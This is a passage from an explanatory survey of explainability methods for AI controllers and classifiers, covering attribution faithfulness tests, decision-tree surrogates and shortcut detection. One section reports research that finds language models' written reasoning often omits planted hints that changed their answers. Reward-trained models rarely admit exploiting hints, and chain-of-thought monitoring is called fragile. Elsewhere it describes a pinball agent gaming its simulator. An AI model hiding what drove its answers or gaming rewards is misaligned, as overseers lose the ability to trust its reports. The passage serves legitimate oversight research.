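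In simulation, the tree predicted the right behaviour 90% of the time, as did a small neural network trained on the same records. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that many of the errors arose because they had not recorded the software's internal state. If so, better wording wouldn't help, because the explanations can't include a cause that is missing from the tree's input.

One of four consecutive explanations from a single mission is false. The vehicle had already begun its survey, but the recorded type of progress led the tree to predict a different behaviour. An operator would have read a well-formed sentence about something the vehicle was not doing. The tree had used three states for this prediction, but the Shapley values attributed it entirely to the current objective. So the stated cause of a prediction can depend on how the program derives it from the tree.

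In a trial with two real surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, accuracy rose to 99% over 1,331 records. The trial was probably easier than the simulation because it left out holding position, which the tree had sometimes confused with other behaviours. Like any copy, the tree can also predict the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Gavriilidis and colleagues evaluated the explanations informally and left a formal user study for later.

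### A language model as narrator

Prepared sentences are stiff, and somebody has to write new ones whenever the controller learns a new behaviour. A language model avoids this work because it can describe almost anything in fluent prose, even without access to the controller.

In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated car to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop, as the passenger asks. When the car's action conflicts with the request, the language model GPT-4.1-mini explains why. It receives the request, a short description of the action and a summary of what is within 50 m of the car, but nothing from the network that chose the action. It is instructed to give the most safety-relevant reason nearby.

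Suppose the car slows down 40 m before a traffic light because the car in front is too close. If the language model ranks the light as more important for safety, the passenger will hear about the light. The passenger would hear the same sentence if the network had responded to the light, so the sentence is not evidence of which one caused the car to slow down. In one published example, the explanation for a burst of acceleration is that the car is merging smoothly with the traffic ahead. But the simulated road has one lane in each direction and the car can change only its speed, so it had no lane to merge into. Braoui and colleagues judged the explanations by reading them, and describe this one as representative of the most effective.

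*AIS-LLM* (2025) presents a language model that forecasts ships' movements and assesses collision risk from tracking data. A rule-based program generated the training texts by converting position, speed, heading and risk into sentences, so people did not have to write explanations. A model trained this way learns to report the traffic situation in standard phrases. The phrases may well be accurate, but the training texts contain nothing about how the model reaches its forecasts.

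A language model can explain a controller's decisions better if it is given a readable copy of the controller. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a decision tree to an agent's recorded behaviour, find the path of questions that leads to its present action and give that path to a language model. They tested this in a simulated rescue mission where some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it and others explored every room first. In situations where both strategies led to the same action, the language model correctly identified an exploring agent's strategy in 90% of cases when it was given the path, but in none when it was given examples of the agent's behaviour or no information about its behaviour. In those cases it described the agents as clearing rubble, presumably because one would expect that of a rescue robot.

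Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move. With explanations written from the tree, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations written from examples of behaviour. The explanations written from examples therefore seem to have made predictions worse. Yet the participants showed no clear preference between the two kinds and could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts.

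Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even the better explanations may not represent the agent's actual decision process. They also expect the method to work better with statements like "the robot went to the kitchen" than with a series of velocity commands. The docking agent is one of the harder cases because it issues five thruster commands at every step.

Asking a language model follow-up questions doesn't settle whether its explanation is faithful. In *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had a model explain four driving scenes and then asked it about causes, alternatives and what-ifs. It answered correctly in three scenes, which the researchers count as a sign of faithfulness. But a model that knows how traffic usually works could answer correctly whatever had produced its first explanation. Simulations provide firmer evidence because they show how the vehicles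 behave when something changes. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) gives a language model simulation results to draw on. The model's explanations are rated partly on whether they are satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and a false explanation could score well on all three.

### A language model explaining its own decision

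In Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem's *CORALL* (2026), the language model makes the decisions. It receives navigation data and collision-risk measures, identifies the type of encounter under the collision rules, then chooses a manoeuvre and explains it. Separate software steers the ship along the resulting path. Agyei and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 22 standard encounters and ran it on a low-cost processor to time its decisions.

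Such an explanation may be false even though the same model produced both the decision and the reasons. The model's instructions contain the principles of the collision rules, so it could cite the right rule whether or not that rule determined its choice. In a simpler case, circuit tracing showed that a language model's description of how it did addition was false.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, because the model computes each new word from all the text before it. That ties the reasoning more closely to the answer than an explanation written afterwards. But other things in the input can also influence the answer, and the written reasoning may leave them out.

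### Testing with a planted hint

Researchers can test for such omissions by adding an influence themselves. Suppose a language model has to decide what a ship should do about a ferry crossing from starboard, and it chooses to give way. The researchers ask again, adding the line "An experienced captain believes the ship should hold its course", and now the model chooses to hold course. If its reasoning mentions only distances and speeds, it has left out something that changed the decision. Over many questions, the measure is

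$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer}}.$$

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, as described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a longer explanation is not a sign of a more honest one. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training rewarded models for exploiting a hint, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

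Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six similar hints, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint given in words changed the answer to the one it suggested. Young measured acknowledgement of the hints in two ways. In one, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and counted any match as acknowledgement, then three language models voted on the rest.

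| Hint | Judged to depend on the hint | Phrase search, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

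The example of the professor's opinion shows how much the definition matters. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the judge found that it presented the answer as based on something else. An investigator reading such a text would know that the model had seen the opinion, but not that the opinion had determined the answer.

By the judge's count, the models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that the model has improved.

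The test has weaknesses. Adding any text to a question can change the model's answer when the decision is close, and an answer that changes for an unrelated reason will sometimes match the suggested option. Such cases unfairly lower the faithfulness rate. Young also compared the two automatic classification methods only with each other and had no people check the results. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the more basic objection that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

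Tests with planted hints can also detect only the influences that researchers think to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

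### Written reasoning as evidence

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model without mirroring its internal computation, as long as it tends to reveal behaviour that matters for safety. If the reasoning in the ferry example mentions the captain's opinion, an investigator can test whether that opinion affected the answer by removing the line and asking again. The investigator learns much less from an omission, because models often leave out influences of this kind.

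Sometimes the written reasoning also helps produce the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The models often reached the same answer, but how much the answer depended on the text varied widely from task to task. If changing the reasoning changes the answer, the reasoning is at least one of its causes.

The reasoning is also far more informative than the final answer. In a rougher count by keywords, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but some of it may be simply because the models had been told to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a ship that logged only its language model's final explanation would lose much of what an investigator could use.

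Developers already rely on this evidence. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says monitoring chains of thought has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour in its models, and OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling the method valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model will hold for the next.

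Fluency is not evidence that an explanation is true, because a language model can write equally well about a cause that mattered and one that didn't. Suppose a ship's display reads "Turning to starboard to give way to the ferry." The radar log can confirm that the ferry was there, and the compass record can confirm that the ship turned. That may be all an officer needs to decide whether the turn is safe. But neither record can confirm that the ship turned because of the ferry. To find out, someone has to rerun the decision without the ferry, as in the example of the moored boat.

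## Checking that an explanation is faithful to the model

Rerunning a decision without the ferry tests only one statement about one decision, so developers who want to use an explanation method for thousands of decisions have to test it more broadly. A practical order is to compare any copy of the model with the original, remove the inputs marked as important in the explanation, scramble the model's weights, repeat the calculation, and plant a known cause. Each check can expose certain faults, but none can prove that an explanation is faithful.

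### Comparing a copy with its model

If an explanation comes from a copy of the network, such as the docking tree, the copy should give the same commands as the network in dockings that weren't used to build it. Developers should report agreement separately for failures and for rare conditions, and may have to create such cases in simulation, because average agreement can be high even if the copy differs from the network in every failure. For example, if the copy matches the network in 990 of 1,000 dockings and the network fails in 10, the ten mismatches could be exactly the ten failures, which are the dockings an investigator most wants explained. The docking trees show why this matters, since their errors were usually small but occasionally large.

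The invented thrust controller, $f = 10 + 10d + 30u + 20du$, shows how far a copy can go wrong outside normal conditions. Here $d$ is the ship's nearness to the quay and $u$ its speed. If ships normally slow down steadily as they approach, so that $u = 1 - d$, the formula becomes

$$f = 10 + 10d + 30(1-d) + 20d(1-d) = 40 - 20d^2.$$

A copy that uses only distance to the quay can match the controller perfectly on every normal approach. When a ship arrives at full speed, the controller orders 70 kN and the copy predicts 20 kN. The copy's explanations were already wrong on the normal approaches, because they left out speed. Developers can catch this by changing one input at a time and checking whether the copy and the controller respond the same way.

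### Removing the important inputs

The same idea works for attributions. If speed really mattered most, taking it away should change the thrust most. For the ship that arrives at full speed, "taking away" an input can mean setting it to zero:

| Set to zero | Thrust | Actual drop | Drop predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 kN | 50 | 40 |
| Nearness | 40 kN | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 10 kN | 60 | 60 |

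Removing inputs one at a time ranks them in the same order as the attributions, but the sizes differ. The combined term $20du$ is zero when either $d$ or $u$ is zero, so removing either input removes all 20 kN, while the Shapley values split it equally between them. A difference in size can therefore come from an interaction between inputs and doesn't show that the attributions are wrong.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey, describe a common way to turn this comparison into a score. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, so lower is better. The score depends on which removals the developers include, as a comparison between the Shapley values and the slopes from LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood shows:

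| Explanation | Nearness, speed | One input removed at a time | Also both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 20, 40 | 100 | 67 |
| Local slopes | 30, 50 | 0 | 133 |

The slopes score better in one column and the Shapley values in the other. No pair of numbers could score zero in the last column, because numbers that correctly predict the separate drops of 30 and 50 add up to 80, while the combined drop is only 60.

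Other scores measure the output when only the inputs an explanation marks as important are kept. For example, a controller might order 40 kN of thrust if either of two sensors detects the quay, plus 10 kN if the ship is drifting. When both sensors detect the quay and the ship is drifting, the thrust is 50 kN. Suppose one explanation names the first sensor and another names the drift. Removing the first sensor changes nothing, because the second still detects the quay, while removing the drift lowers the thrust by 10 kN, so the drift scores better when the named input is removed. But the first sensor alone would produce 40 kN and the drift alone only 10 kN, so the first sensor scores better when only the named input is kept. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two scores and infidelity can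 each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

The test result also depends on the value that replaces a removed input. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image network by replacing the most important pixels with black, noise, blurred surroundings and other values. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, and they proved that this happens even for linear models. The invented leaf of the docking tree, $0.8x - 30u + 5$, shows why. At 20 m and 0.4 m/s, setting distance $x$ to zero changes the force by 16 kN and setting speed $u$ to zero changes it by 12 kN, so distance seems more important. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each input instead makes speed seem more important, because the force changes by an average of 15 kN for speed and 0.4 kN for distance.

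Like Kernel SHAP, removal tests can create inputs that never occur. Picard and colleagues found that the fillings that removed the most information also made the images least realistic. One remedy is to train one model without the important inputs and another without randomly chosen inputs, then see how much worse the first performs. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it requires a lot of computation. Each retraining of the docking agent would take about 6 million interactions and produce a different controller from the one that needs explaining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that the model was trained to handle.

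A developer with a simulator can nearly meet that condition by moving the ship or a moored boat and letting the simulator recalculate every input. However, this tests a change in the whole situation rather than in one input.

### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone replaces its learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on heat maps of images. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the labels.

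Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the bird in the photograph, but it can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

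The result for integrated gradients was mixed. The bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values soon lost any correlation with the original. Sarpong and Commey list the method as passing without mentioning how easily the map could mislead a person looking at it. The image shows through because the method multiplies slopes by input values. The docking tree's importances have the same weakness if nobody rescales the inputs. At 300 m and 3 m/s, distance is numerically a hundred times larger than speed and would dominate under most random weights.

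Failing the test is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task, and that guided backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects. An explanation that passes depends on the model but may still describe it incorrectly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects in images, as a ship's camera system might.

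### Repeating the calculation

If repeated runs of LIME or a sampled version of SHAP give different results for the same decision, more samples may help. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of samples until the attributions hardly changed. LIME needed 3,000 samples for a model with seven inputs. For Kernel SHAP, they used all 128 combinations of those inputs, which removed the randomness.

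A second way to repeat an explanation is to change the inputs slightly and run it again. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions when the inputs move by no more than a chosen distance. A large value is harder to interpret than a difference between identical runs, because the docking network switches between formulas and a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly when it does. A low value does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful, since a display that always reported "speed: 40, nearness: 20" would have a maximum sensitivity of zero.

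### Planting a known cause

Developers can check faithfulness most directly by building a model whose reasons they already know. For example, they could add a rule to the docking controller that pushes the bow to port whenever an obstacle is within 20 m to starboard, confirm in simulation that the rule works, and see whether the explanation mentions the obstacle.

It is essential to confirm that the model uses the rule planted in the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right answer in the data from those the model uses. A network trained on artificial data may reach the right answer using other features, and an explanation that reports those features would be faithful even though it missed the planted cause. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing artificial data with models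 built by hand. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) instead trains a network to recognise shapes on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the shape, and assumes that a heat map highlighting the background is wrong.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests explanations of language models' decisions by planting rules that should determine a decision. The four larger models it reports on followed these rules in 88.4% to 96.5% of cases. The benchmark scores explanations only in those cases, because otherwise an explanation could lose points for correctly leaving out a rule the model had ignored.

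Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the model's internals. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports the effects of altering 116 internal patterns of the kind sparse autoencoders find, and compares those effects with the patterns' SHAP values. For a linear classifier, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect and about zero for its direction. Using the classifier's own weights instead of SHAP values raised the correlation for direction to 0.41.

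Like planted hints, these tests are limited because a method that finds a simple switch might still miss a strategy that depends on all eight of the docking agent's working inputs.

### When explanation methods disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods and hope that they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had seen methods disagree. Most counted methods as disagreeing when they named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, and hardly anyone compared the numerical scores given to each feature.

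The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news texts and photographs. One of their measures is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\text{features in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}.$$

The comparison on the COMPAS data used the top five of seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so the fraction they share can't fall below 0.6, and high values are weak evidence of agreement. Rank correlation is more informative, and it was negative for several defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods. On news texts, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over large patches, while integrated gradients and a smoothed gradient method had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

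Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output using the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat missing inputs, and finally measuring the sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement.

In a separate study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations of a COMPAS prediction. They often justified their choice by a method's theory or publication date (33%) or by how well the explanation matched their intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful to the model. Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve the conflict, so the paper's much-quoted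 figure that 86% had no principled method refers to these 12 people. The other two used a measure such as fidelity.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This might make a model easier to explain, but two methods can agree because they share a flaw. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that developers can also manipulate a model's explanations.

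### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better sampling can't fix every problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that, like SHAP and integrated gradients, are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. When a model adds up a separate effect for each input, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get on its own.

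An attribution may not show whether slowing a ship down would lower or raise the thrust its controller orders. For example, two controllers might use speed as their only input. The first orders thrust in proportion to speed, reaching 40 kN at full speed. The second orders no thrust when the ship is stationary, rises to 60 kN at half speed, then falls in a straight line to 40 kN at full speed. Any complete method that uses the stationary ship as its baseline gives speed an attribution of 40 kN for both controllers at full speed. If the ship were a tenth slower, the first would order 36 kN and the second 44 kN.

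The main theorem generalises this. Someone sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours near the current situation, such as thrust rising or falling with speed. Across all the models that fit each description, the worst-case chances of a correct answer satisfy

$$P(\text{correct if rising}) + P(\text{correct if falling}) \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, with a baseline that includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this second condition.

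A worst case over all possible networks may not describe trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

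The theorem leaves a good deal standing. Attributions still correctly divide up a difference from a baseline, if that is what the user wants to know. For linear models, they also reveal how the output responds to each input. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. And anyone who can run the model can simply try the change in question. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, the chance that $n$ random trials within a range $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is

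$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If thrust changes by at most 50 kN per unit of speed, 20 trials within a range of 0.1 would detect an effect of 0.5 kN with a probability of about 99%. The number of trials rises exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten inputs that takes about 20,000 runs, still fewer than the 25,600 that Kernel SHAP might need for one moment of a docking.

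Attributing the output to groups of inputs can also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this and shows that separate attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. For the thrust controller, "nearness and speed together added 60 kN" is exact and doesn't require splitting the shared 20 kN between them.

### What to report

Software makes many of these scores easy to calculate. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, uses two faithfulness measures from the Quantus toolkit. Choosing a score is harder. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight and find that the scores differ in their assumptions about what the explanation means, which situations they compare and how they combine the results. They argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation will be used for.

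A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. The official guidance doesn't require a single method. It gives two examples, one comparing the applicant with people at or just above the passing score and the other with all applicants. These can lead to different reasons, so a lender has to justify whom it compares the applicant with, as well as its calculations.

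Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for reporting attributions, including the baseline, the treatment of missing inputs, the number of samples and at least one test each of faithfulness and stability. It is a proposal and not an agreed standard. A report on a ship's controller should also state the question and say whether the tests covered rare and failed manoeuvres. For the 70 kN of reverse thrust, the minimum might look like this:

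| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why 70 kN, and not the 10 kN for a stationary ship at the harbour entrance? |
| Model and output | The thrust controller itself, not a copy; reverse thrust in kN |
| Inputs | Nearness and speed, each from 0 to 1 |
| Method | Exact Shapley values; missing inputs set to zero |
| Result | Speed +40 kN, nearness +20 kN |
| Removal test | Without speed −50 kN, without nearness −30 kN, without both −60 kN |
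| Dependence on the model | Attributions change when the formula's constants change |
| Stability | No random sampling, so repeated runs are identical |
| Cases tested | This arrival at full speed only; no other rare or failed approaches |
| Known limits | 20 kN arises only from nearness and speed together; the values don't predict the effect of a small change in speed |

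## Using explanations to find errors and bias

A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, for example by relying on a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Researchers call this a shortcut or a spurious cue, or sometimes the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was actually reacting to his questioners' facial expressions. He couldn't answer when their faces were hidden, and a model with a shortcut can fail in the same way when the cue is missing. An ordinary test won't reveal the problem if the test data contain the same cue, but a faithful explanation might.

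### From a surprising explanation to a repair

The docking agent could have learned a shortcut because it trained in one harbour with one berth. Near the quay, the distance to the nearest obstacle shrinks along with the distance to the berth, so the agent might slow down for any obstacle as if it were the quay. Its developers could look for such a fault in six steps:

1. Collect explanations that would surprise a seafarer, such as braking attributed to a pier that the ship is passing at a safe distance.
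2. Group similar explanations to see what the situations have in common.
3. Form a hypothesis, such as "The agent mistakes piers for the quay."
4. Move the pier in the simulator, change nothing else, and see whether the ship brakes somewhere else.
5. Repair the agent, for instance by retraining it in harbours with piers in different places.
6. Test it again in a harbour without a pier, and in one where the pier is nowhere near the berth.

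The explanation is only a lead until moving the pier confirms it.

### Horses recognised by a tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models that recognised objects in photographs, a neural network and an older type of image model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both recognised horses very accurately in the test photographs. The researchers then made heat maps by passing each model's output backwards through its calculation and dividing it among the pixels. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source, and nobody had noticed these tags in the collection of 9,963 images.

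Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the classifier's confidence that the image showed a horse, but hardly affected the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

Checking thousands of heat maps by hand is slow, so they also wrote a program that groups similar ones. It found four ways the older classifier recognised a horse: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide pictures. It also found a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when looking through its heat maps. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make photographs square, which was usually plain blue in pictures of the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. A person still had to look at the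 groups and recognise that the padding had nothing to do with aeroplanes.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can exploit their simulators in a similar way. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that scored extremely well at a pinball video game by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over the same switch. The network's heat maps did not highlight the flippers, which it never used. A real pinball table would have detected the nudging and ended the game. The docking agent might likewise depend on the absence of wind in its simulator.

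### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate program that learned readable rules produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have put them in danger.

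The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead. Their evidence came from a readable model trained on the same data, and nobody showed the fault inside a network. Training a readable model can be a good way to find problems that other models might learn from the same data.

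Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on records from the same study. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also received care earlier. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the old networks had also learned the chest pain pattern. The researchers didn't know this in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had found no rule about it.

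An expert can repair the newer model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The repaired model may score worse on the hospital records, where asthma patients did die less often. A fair test would need asthma patients who had not received the extra care, and withholding that care would be unethical. The repair therefore rests on medical knowledge and can't be fully tested.

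### X-rays and the marks around the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one US hospital, and the 408 with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, so the networks could use any difference between the two sources as a shortcut. When the researchers tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance.

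Heat maps suggested what caused this drop. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these letters between positive and negative X-rays. Giving a negative X-ray a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the reverse swap lowered them. Since any edit might change a network's output, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect.

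Testing at another hospital can't catch every shortcut, because some work there too. The networks also relied on how patients were positioned, which also differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that doctors probably rarely or never used such models.

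Researchers can also check the data directly for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could learn to rely on the same cue. The method revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. It can only find cues that someone has thought to look for.

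### Cues nobody suspects

Successful cases like these can't show how often explanations miss a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues investigated this by planting three cues in photographs of dogs and in X-rays: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding a cue changed its answer to the class linked to that cue in more than 85% of cases, and as sound if this happened in less than 10%.

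They then compared heat maps from four methods, using a measure of visual similarity. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag in X-rays of hands:

| Heat maps compared | Similarity | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | The method finds the tag |
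| Flawed and sound models on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | The fault stays hidden |
| Sound model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | The method raises a false alarm |

The methods could find the tag in an image that contained it, but they also highlighted it when the model didn't use it. On images without the tag, three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two models' maps differed. But a developer usually has only one model and nothing to compare its maps with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

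*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a similar test with sound. The researchers added coughs to recordings used to train a model that recognises emotions. Explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUC of 0.92. The explanation also gave the cough some importance in one example from a model trained without the added coughs. This may be accurate, since an unfamiliar noise can affect a model even if the model has not learned to rely on it.

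Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
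|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A concept test measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user chooses in advance, such as stripes. Only people who received both the warning and the concept test clearly rejected the flawed model. The heat maps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one even without a warning. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer with mild doubts might still approve the model.

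*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanation methods differently and argues that some may be able to detect unknown cues, so the question remains open. Meanwhile, it makes sense for developers to list possible shortcuts before they look at any explanations. For the docking agent, they could ask seafarers which features of Trondheim harbour other harbours lack.

### Removing a shortcut

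Deleting a misleading cue from a model doesn't always remove its influence. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies image models that first score recognisable concepts, such as "beach" or "webbed feet", and then calculate the answer from those scores. An expert can delete "beach" from a model that identifies birds, but another concept may still carry some information about the beach, or the model may perform badly because it had relied too much on "beach".

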